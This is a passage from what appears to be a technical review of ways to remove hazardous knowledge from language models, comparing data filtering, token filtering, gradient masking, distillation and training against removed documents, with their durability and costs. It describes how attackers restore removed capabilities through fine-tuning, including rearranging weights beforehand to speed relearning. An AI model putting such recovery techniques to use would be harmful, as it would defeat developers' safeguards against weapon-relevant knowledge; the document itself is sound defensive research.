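Filtering therefore removed a third of the lead. Measuring from 25% makes sense, but it makes a drop of 2.9 percentage points sound large, and the small base makes the result sensitive to noise. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much, the reduction could be as small as about 25% or as large as about 41%.

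Both scores are also lower than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer. A model that scores this low may know very little about the subject, and some of its margin above chance could come from test-taking shortcuts that no filter would remove.

The filters also differed in how much they risked harming the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document with two suspicious words, while Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that caused no significant drop on any test of harmless knowledge, including ordinary chemistry and biology. A more aggressive filter might have removed more of the dangerous knowledge, but Chen and colleagues found that filtering too much hurt performance mainly in those same sciences.

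Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on a test set of harmful and harmless documents, using a score called F1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of its flagged documents that are actually harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that they gave written instructions on what to flag, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

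Running the large model over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers tried using it as a second step after the small classifier. The combination filtered worse than the small classifier alone, and the model trained on the filtered text was slightly more accurate on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers therefore used only the small classifier.

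The test set was probably the cause. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them by answering dangerous questions for the harmful set and ordinary science questions for the harmless one. Real training documents are much messier. The large model may also have had an unfair advantage in judging text that it had written. A developer who picks a filter by its score on artificial documents could pick a bad one and find out only after paying for the training run.

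Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. Their result matters more for a closed model, where even a modest reduction adds to the protection from other safeguards.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents works poorly when only part of a document is unwanted. If a general's biography includes a paragraph on his heart surgery, a filter meant to remove medicine must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole biography. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology.

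They tested two ways of doing this. The first, masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p over all tokens. Masking changes the sum to

Σ mᵢ × [−log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)],

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words when it predicts what follows them, so it can pick up something about their meaning. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This hides more but leaves gaps in the text.

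Rathi and Radford found the medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They had another model pick out about 600 features that responded to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. Labeling all the training text this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

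Rathi and Radford filtered the training text of models with 521 million weights, varying the share removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion weights, token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A 30-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model would need only a thirtieth of the filtered model's training compute to predict medical text equally well.

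Such numbers can be large even when the difference in prediction error is moderate, because error falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose the unfiltered model's error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute. The slowdown is then

(error with filtering / error without filtering)^(1/b).

If b were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise the error by 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by 19%. The 7,000 figure probably also involves some extrapolation. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million weights.

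Other tests support the finding that token filtering removed much more. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to open questions about health to be about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect. One token-filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology and did not fall in other subjects.

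### How much training undoes a filter?

The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how far behind the model is before anyone fine-tunes it to restore the missing knowledge. It does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to do so, because fine-tuning on medical articles, which are all about the missing subject, is far more efficient than general training.

Rathi and Radford separately measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo each method. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical articles until each could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. They included a model edited with RMU, the unlearning method that replaces activations on a forbidden subject with junk. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing masking took 3 times as many and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

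The last figure is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The difference in subject may explain part of the gap. Medical information appears throughout ordinary writing, so a document filter misses much of it, whereas techniques in hazardous biology are mostly confined to specialist papers. The studies also compared filtering against different editing methods and measured recovery differently.

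In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical test in November with models of up to about 1 billion weights. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. The largest filtered model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did after training on 100,000 tokens of them, about one token for every 200,000 used in pretraining. Token filtering raised the number of tokens needed to 230,000. Applying RMU to the document-filtered model raised it to 150,000, so adding an edit to the filter helped, but not by much.

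Maiwald and colleagues ran a comparable test on protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other models predict words. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers often release the weights. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on viral proteins.

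| Study | Material removed | Largest model | Test of recovery | Training needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion weights | Exam questions | More than 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | 1 billion weights | Predicting medical articles | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, for under $80 |

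The results for the two kinds of text differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and model size alone is unlikely to account for that. Predicting medical articles is probably easier than answering exam questions. The filtered model is also fine-tuned on such articles, while the unfiltered model it has to match is not. Some of the quick gain may therefore come from learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine. Style helps less on an exam, so O'Brien and colleagues' test is probably closer to what a developer wants to know.

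The protein results suggest that benign fine-tuning doesn't always leave a filtered model unchanged. Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one was still behind. Measurements on non-viral proteins are much closer to measurements on viral proteins than encyclopedia articles are to hazardous biology.

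### Is the resistance due to missing knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues attribute their models' resistance to what the models never learned. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute this, using the same published models. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs yet learn at different speeds when trained further. Before fine-tuning, they switched the model to another such set of weights, which took little compute and gave the model no new information.

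In a short test of 293 training steps, the change made the filtered model learn much faster. Without it, the filtered model correctly answered 58.5% of the questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. With it, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

On questions left out of the training, the advantage of filtering shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, while the filtered model scored 45.3% without the change and 54.0% with it. These questions are the better test because a model can memorise answers it has trained on.

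Rosati and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the resistance in the original study was an artifact of how the weights were arranged. They ran a short test with only three runs per condition and didn't repeat the 10,000-step test. Their main comparison also sped up the filtered model without giving the unfiltered one the same help. But their result shows that a long fine-tuning test can overestimate resistance to an attacker who prepares the weights first, and this may account for some of the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

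Their theoretical argument holds regardless of the experiment. Suppose a network has computed useful features for answering a question, but its final layer ignores them and always gives the same output. That output contains no information about the right answer, but a single training step can be enough to connect the features to it. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal depends on whether the weights contain the answer. A developer who publishes weights also needs to know how quickly the model could learn the answer, which can't be determined from the amount of information alone.

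A language model trained on filtered text has never read the hazardous papers, but it has learned English, general chemistry and how scientific articles work. An attacker therefore has to supply only the hazardous information that was filtered out.

### Harmful text that gets past the filter

Filters also leave some of the unwanted material in the data, and modest labeling errors can undo much of the benefit. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To simulate a worse classifier, they flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the resulting data. Small increases in error greatly reduced the slowdown on medicine, though further errors mattered less once the labels were already bad.

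In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case, in which only half of the training data was labelled. They filtered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language out of the data for models with 800 million weights. The filter let all unlabelled documents through, so it removed only about half of the documents it was meant to remove. The models lost far less than half of their ability in the excluded subjects. On average, they predicted text in those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

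A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that it removes anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this can work well for larger models. A strict filter discards a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But the strictest filters also made the models worse at everything else, and enough good text on a narrow neighbouring subject may not survive.

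Token filtering tolerates some kinds of bad labels well. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, which mark many harmless words as medical. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than ones trained on labels for each token. When they trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones, the strong token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the strong document classifier did not. Being able to use document labels would help with subjects where experts can say which papers are dangerous but don't have time to mark individual words.

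For proteins, at least, models did not readily reconstruct the missing material from related data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models became worse at predicting those families but mostly not others. But the effect was uneven, so a good average could hide families for which the filter did very little. About 78% of the measured loss in one large model came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered model predicted best.

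### Does filtering work better in larger models?

So far, filtering has had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found it for the subjects they excluded in models of up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which a filter leaves in place. Larger models learn more of the subject itself, so they lose more when it is missing.

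Protein models followed the same pattern. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered models got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

It is less clear whether larger filtered models are also harder to restore. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, restoring viral prediction took at least 30 times as much computing in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 150 million. Much of the increase came from larger models needing more computing per token, although they also needed more tokens. Glarou and Jaggi saw no such increase for document filtering. Their smallest filtered model needed 130,000 tokens to catch up, and their largest needed 100,000.

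Roland and colleagues reported that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but they fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens. That amount was much smaller relative to a large model's training data than to a small one's. They expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power would recover part of the ability.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses or from a few examples in the prompt. None of these experiments used a language model with more than 6.9 billion weights, and the ones that measured scaling stopped at 5 billion, so they can't show whether this happens in the much larger models that developers now release. The experiments also used stand-ins such as medicine and multiple-choice biology. A model that fails those tests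 could still be useful to someone who already has expertise, and passing them doesn't mean that a model could help with a weapon.

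## Can training be arranged so that a capability is easier to remove or harder to restore?

Training can be arranged to make a capability easier to remove or harder to restore, at least in small models. A developer can reserve some of a model's weights for an unwanted subject and delete them after training, train a fresh model to copy the outputs of an edited one, or filter the training data and then use some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. In tests by the researchers who proposed them, each method made the capability much harder to restore through further training than an ordinary edit did. Only the copying method can start from a finished model, and it needs much of the computing power of a new training run.

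### Reserving weights for an unwanted subject

The weights that store a model's knowledge of biology usually also serve other subjects, so a developer can't simply delete them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed controlling which weights learn from which data. For each training example, the program computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Setting a weight's gradient to zero stops the example from changing that weight.

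Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that then process each word separately. Training treats text differently depending on its label:

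- Text labelled as unwanted passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless passes through with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text, which makes up most of the data, trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

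The 2024 version blocked gradients while they were passing backward through the network. This disturbed the updates to other weights and let some unwanted text change weights that the developer meant to keep. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the forbidden ones just before the update. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, it removed more of the model's knowledge of the unwanted subject and did less damage to its other knowledge.

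### Where the unlabelled text ends up

Filtering can't undo the effect of a harmful document that it misses, because the model trains on that document like any other. With SGTM, the model also trains on missed documents in the ordinary way, but much of what it learns from them still ends up in the reserved weights.

The labelled examples start this process by teaching the reserved weights something about the subject. Those weights then become active when similar text appears, labelled or not. Active units get larger updates, so the reserved weights learn more from the new text and respond more strongly the next time. They may also predict the text well enough that the other weights have less error to correct.

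Shilov and colleagues checked this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they measured gradients without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the reserved weights than English text did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone can't explain why they learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

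They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

By this definition, a filter always has a leakage of 100%. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but these are tiny models. Spanish is also an unusually easy case, because almost every word identifies a text as Spanish. Hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary virology, so the reserved weights might respond to both.

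### A comparison with filtering on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic. Articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology, so these labels naturally include errors about which articles count as unwanted, known as label noise.

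They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each method, the table shows what fraction of the unfiltered model's training compute would have been enough to predict each kind of text as well as that method's model did.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
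|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Other subjects | 110% | 115% | 95% |

(The filters exceed 100% on other subjects because the models spent the freed training time on them.)

SGTM removed the most biology. It kept far more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but less than the weak filter. A developer would prefer SGTM here only if removing the last few percent of biology mattered a lot. The case for SGTM is stronger if larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. If the labels are perfect, filtering removes the subject just as well and does less harm to everything else.

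SGTM also held up well when the researchers fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text. A model edited with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on a forbidden subject, needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

That sevenfold gain is relative to editing. SGTM was about as durable as data filtering, since the strictly filtered model also took 350 steps and the weakly filtered one took 325. SGTM stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for the first 150 steps. But when the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general ability, its biology knowledge at first came back faster than the weakly filtered model's. This suggests that SGTM had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

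One SGTM run can also produce two models, a full one for approved users and a reduced one for everybody else. But in the main experiment the full model was poor at biology, equivalent to 15% of the unfiltered model's training, because the labelled biology text had trained only a few weights. Letting that text update more of the network raised this to 70%, but the reduced model then kept 12%, more than after either filter, so the developer has to trade the full model's usefulness against the reduced model's safety.

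### Copying an edited model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), the student gives it q(v), and training minimises

Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)],

which is zero when the two agree exactly.

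Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs reveal little about how durable an edit is. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

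The bilingual model kept internal structure that its outputs no longer showed. The fresh student had only the outputs to learn from, so it never built that structure. This suggests a way to make an ordinary edit last:

1. Edit the finished model with a standard unlearning method.
2. Create a student with random weights.
3. Train the student to copy the edited model's outputs on the original training data, which needs no labels.

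Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, on Korean and on multiplication and division. The students resisted relearning much better than the edited models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the edit was poor. In the arithmetic test, RMU had also damaged addition and subtraction, and distilling that model gave the weakest result.

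Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the edited model only partly. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the noise is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and shrinking alone can also work. The damaged model then copies the edited one until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the material to keep.

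A higher α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The results on a real open-weight model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP. They could repair the model with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. With α = 0.25, the knowledge was harder to restore, but the score on the general exam MMLU fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on Korean and arithmetic, the score fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and damage. A developer with the original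 data and enough computing power could probably do better, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

### Would it be simpler to label all the data?

Filtering doesn't require people to label every document, so the figure of 0.01% may overstate how much labelling distillation saves. A developer can label a small sample, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to sort the rest. An edited model may do much the same thing. RMU seems to make a model detect the forbidden subject and produce noise when it appears, so a student that copies the model learns nothing useful from those passages. If so, distillation filters the data with a classifier inside the teacher, and a separate classifier would take less compute to run and be easier to check.

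If a developer plans to distil a model anyway, filtering the training text isn't a complete substitute for editing the teacher, because the teacher's predictions can contain information that is missing from the text. Suppose a toxin can be made from either of two chemicals and a harmless document mentions only the first. Where the document names the first chemical, an unedited teacher may also give the second a high probability, and a student that copies those probabilities learns about both. Removing the documents that name the second chemical would not prevent this, but editing the teacher might.

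The developer can also test an edited teacher, and edit it again if necessary, before starting the distillation. With filtering, the developer learns how the model behaves only after the training run. But a teacher that fails an exam on the subject may still give useful predictions on some of the training text, so a failed exam doesn't guarantee that the student will lack the capability. For a new model with no planned distillation, filtering and ordinary training still seem simpler.

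### Training against the removed documents

DETER, a method from Glarou and Jaggi, adds a second use for the documents that a filter removes. The researchers trained models to be ignorant of medicine, in these steps:

1. A classifier ranks all the training documents by how medical they are.
2. The developer removes the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens.
3. The most medical documents, which contain 5% of all tokens, become the forget set.
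4. Training proceeds on the remaining 80%, but after every 50 ordinary steps the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting a batch from the forget set.

These suppression steps, a technique known as gradient ascent, add about 2% to the computing needed for training.

One cut-off removed 20% of the tokens and caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, though more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. The other selected the forget set, which has to contain fewer non-medical documents because the model trains against everything in it. In that set, 94% of the documents were medical.

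A DETER model with about 1 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model at predicting papers from the medical database PubMed. A model needed 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. DETER's advantage over filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest. The DETER model predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model. On biology exam questions, it did slightly worse than the model with filtering alone but better than the one with filtering and RMU.

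The timing of gradient ascent seems to matter more than the objective. Glarou and Jaggi also applied it to a finished filtered model with 521 million weights, and fine-tuning then needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as it did after filtering alone. When they applied it during pretraining, fine-tuning needed 13.5 times as many. This may be because the ordinary training steps keep repairing the model's general abilities between suppression steps, so the model has to develop without relying on medical knowledge.

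Optimisers, the programs that update the weights, keep running averages of past gradients. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the suppression of medicine looked far stronger, but almost all of the added effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also severely damaged the model's performance in biology. DETER therefore keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step.

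DETER's advantage is less clear on medical exam questions. It outperformed document filtering throughout a longer attack of about 16 million tokens, but by the end it was no better than token-level filtering. Some of its resistance might come from weights that happen to learn slowly. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best learning rate but did not try rearranging the weights first, as Rosati and colleagues had done with filtered models.

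### Why the durability figures differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted about 3,000 times as much fine-tuning as Glarou and Jaggi's. The table also includes Shilov and colleagues' filtered models and compares the amount of fine-tuning with the amount of pretraining. Its figures are rounded.

| Study | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining |
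|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | More than 300 million | More than 0.054% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 0.25 billion | 5.1 billion | 85–92 million | 1.7–1.8% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |

Part of the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' result and Glarou and Jaggi's comes from the amount of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained on much more text, so an attacker had more training to make up. When both results are measured as a share of pretraining, the gap shrinks from a factor of 3,000 to a little over 100.

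O'Brien and colleagues' exam questions were also probably a harder test than predicting medical papers. But Shilov and colleagues measured prediction too, on a smaller model, and still needed about 900 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi. The difference probably comes from what the unfiltered models had trained on. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and was tested on other articles of the same kind, so a filtered model had to learn a lot of biology to match it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages but was tested on research papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written.

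Glarou and Jaggi's own exam results support this. They scored models by how improbable they found the correct answers to medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million weights was 1.37 units worse than the unfiltered one. When it had caught up at predicting PubMed papers, after 0.12 million tokens, it was 1.54 units worse. It had therefore regained none of its lost ability on the questions. (Fine-tuning on papers may make any model a little worse at answering questions, so it could still have learned some medicine.)

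Differences in the size of each training step also make the results harder to compare. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens per step, so their filtered model caught up in two or three steps and the one with RMU in about four. DETER took about 51 steps. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology per step, so their experiment could not have produced a figure as low as 0.10 million tokens.

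Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies. Multiplying O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens by DETER's factor of 20 would not reliably predict a model that resists 6 billion. The figure of 0.10 million also doesn't mean that an attacker could restore dangerous biological knowledge to a filtered model with a few dozen papers. Nobody has yet tested DETER on hazardous biology or compared it directly with SGTM.

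### Which methods still work after a late discovery?

SGTM helps only with subjects that the developer chose before training. The developer can train the full model, study it and delete the reserved weights months later. But if it reserved weights only for virology and then finds that the model is also good at writing malware, it has no reserved weights to delete for that ability.

DETER also has to happen during pretraining, but it can start partway through. In a model with 521 million weights, starting the suppression steps 60% of the way through made the suppressed capability slightly harder to restore than starting at once, but did more harm to the model's performance in biology. A developer that notices a problem midway through a long run might therefore still be able to use DETER. The result would probably be worse than in this test, where filtering had kept most medical documents out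 from the start. In the smallest models, suppression without filtering still slowed recovery, but with a much worse trade-off between durability and general ability.

Of these methods, only distillation can still be used once training is over. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers behind that work, argues that no edit that takes little compute is likely to survive a determined attacker, because removing a capability means rebuilding the structure that supports it. This is a suspicion based on small models, and a better editing method could still prove it wrong. The account's practical advice is easier to accept. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can edit the large one first at little extra cost. A developer without such a plan would have to pay for distillation just to remove the capability,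 and retraining on filtered data may cost only slightly more.

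## What does each approach cost?

Filtering is cheap if a developer does it before a training run it already planned to pay for, but expensive if the developer finds a problem late and has to train the model again. An edit to a finished model takes only a few GPU-hours (one hour's work by one of the chips that train AI models), but tuning it, testing it and repeating it for later versions cost much more.

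It is easy to confuse four different costs here:

- labelling, which means deciding which items in the data are harmful
- training on the data, which costs about the same with or without a filter
- retraining, when the developer finds a problem after the run has ended
- repetition, since each new problem and each new version of the model needs its own edit

### The price of Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, lists 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 33 days on the 256 GPUs it describes. Gandikota and colleagues give 150,000 for the same training, but they cite the model card for version 1.4. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group behind the first version, also lists 150,000 hours. The heading above the 200,000 figure still reads "Stable Diffusion v1", so Stability AI evidently adapted the older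 card. But it also raised the estimate of carbon emissions in proportion, so 200,000 is probably the better figure for version 2.

Version 2.0 was a new model, so Stability AI would have used most of those hours anyway, and neither number measures the computing needed for filtering. To filter the pictures, Stability AI applied an existing classifier and chose a cut-off. The card doesn't list a separate figure for this step, but running a small classifier once on each picture should take very little computing compared with training a large network on the same pictures.

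The 200,000 hours do apply to a developer that discovers a problem after training and wants to start again with better data.

For comparison, the settings that Gandikota and colleagues published give a rough estimate of the computation needed for one edit. ESD takes 1,000 steps with one picture each. In an average step, the program runs about half of a 50-step generation and makes two predictions at each generation step, for a total of 50 passes through the denoising network. The frozen copy adds two passes, and updating the weights takes about as much computation as three more. The whole edit therefore takes the equivalent of about 55,000 passes.

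The base model of version 2.0 trained for 1.4 million steps of 2,048 pictures each. At three passes per picture, that is 8.6 billion passes, about 156,000 times as many as the edit. Some of the training used smaller pictures, which lowers the ratio to about 110,000. One edit therefore takes between one and two GPU-hours, though it might take somewhat longer in practice because a GPU is inefficient when it processes one picture at a time.

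Loosening a filter late also takes compute. According to the model card *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, the base model of version 2.1 was trained for another 220,000 steps after the developers moved the cut-off for explicit pictures from 0.1 to 0.98, which is 16% as many steps as the original base model took. If each step took about the same compute, correcting the filter used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, far less than retraining from scratch but thousands of times as much as an edit.

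### What a filter adds to a planned run

O'Brien and colleagues counted 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for building their two-stage biology filter and applying it to all the training text. That is 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² operations it took to train one model.

About two thirds of the filter's share went to using a large language model to label documents and write training examples for the classifier. Training the classifier took about 2%, and running it on the training text took most of the rest. The developer can reuse the examples and the classifier for its next model, so a second filtered run would add only about 0.25%.

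This share should shrink further as models grow. Training a model with P weights on D tokens takes about kPD operations, where k was 8.32 in this experiment. A classifier with p weights that reads a fraction f of the tokens takes about 2pfD. Running the filter therefore adds

2pf / kP

to the cost of training. The amount of text cancels out, so with the same classifier, a model ten times as large would make the filter's share a tenth as big.

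Filtering looks much worse when measured in machine time. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. One training run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, so by this measure filtering added 18%.

Both figures can be right if the GPUs performed far fewer operations per second during filtering than during training. In training, each GPU averaged 558 trillion operations per second. Spreading the filter's operations over 2,880 GPU-hours gives about 25 trillion per second. At the training speed, the filter would have needed 130 GPU-hours.

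The keyword stage probably explains much of the gap between 130 and 2,880 hours. It searches about 500 million documents for 6,178 terms, and it runs on CPUs, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their count. If the GPUs sat idle during that search, a team could get much closer to 130 hours by running it on cheaper machines first, rather than renting a GPU cluster for the whole job and paying for all 2,880.

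### Classifying every token

Rathi and Radford's token filters have no keyword stage, so the classifier has to process all the text. Their final classifier combines two networks of 224 million weights each, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards. Rathi and Radford say it uses a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

The classifier should add little compute to the training of a large model, but it added proportionally more for the smaller models in the paper. Running the classifier's two networks takes about 2 × 448 million operations per token, while training the paper's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, took about 6 × 1.8 billion. Running the classifier therefore added about 8%, and training its two networks from scratch added roughly another 12%. For a model with 70 billion weights, running the same classifier would add about 0.2%.

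They kept the cost of labels down by running their labelling model, which has 9 billion weights, on only 128,000 documents.

A small specialised classifier also scored higher than a large general one. A general-purpose classifier with 395 million weights reached an F1 score of 0.794 on medical tokens. Two networks of 61 million weights each, trained partly on medical papers, reached 0.834. Making them almost four times as large raised the score only to 0.856.

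A developer that also wants an unfiltered version for approved users may not need two full training runs. Rathi and Radford expect the developer could train the filtered model first, then train it on the removed text at reasonable cost.

### Making an edit and testing it

Unlearning takes very little compute. One pass through the 24,453 papers in the biology forget set and an equal number of harmless documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, would process about 100 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining. At the speed of that pretraining, the pass would take about three GPU-hours, or four with methods such as RMU, which need an extra pass through the original model.

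Few developers would accept their first attempt at editing a model, though. Che and colleagues produced 65 edited models to compare eight methods. At four GPU-hours each, fifty attempts would use 200 GPU-hours, more than the 130 that an efficient data filter might need.

Testing an edit can take far more computation than making it. Gandikota and colleagues generated 4,703 pictures to check one edit for nudity, 30,000 to check overall quality and 10,000 to check ten kinds of object. At 100 passes per picture, these tests took about 4.5 million passes, roughly 80 times as many as the edit. Checking closely related concepts, or whether fine-tuning brings the capability back, would take more. The developer also has to repeat the tests after every later edit, because the damage from several edits can add up.

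Thorough testing of language models is becoming more expensive for another reason. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do better the more one spends on running them. A cheap test could therefore underestimate what an edited model can still do.

### Costs outside the computing budget

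A filter also removes some useful data. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in their test sets, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", which often appear in ordinary medical writing.

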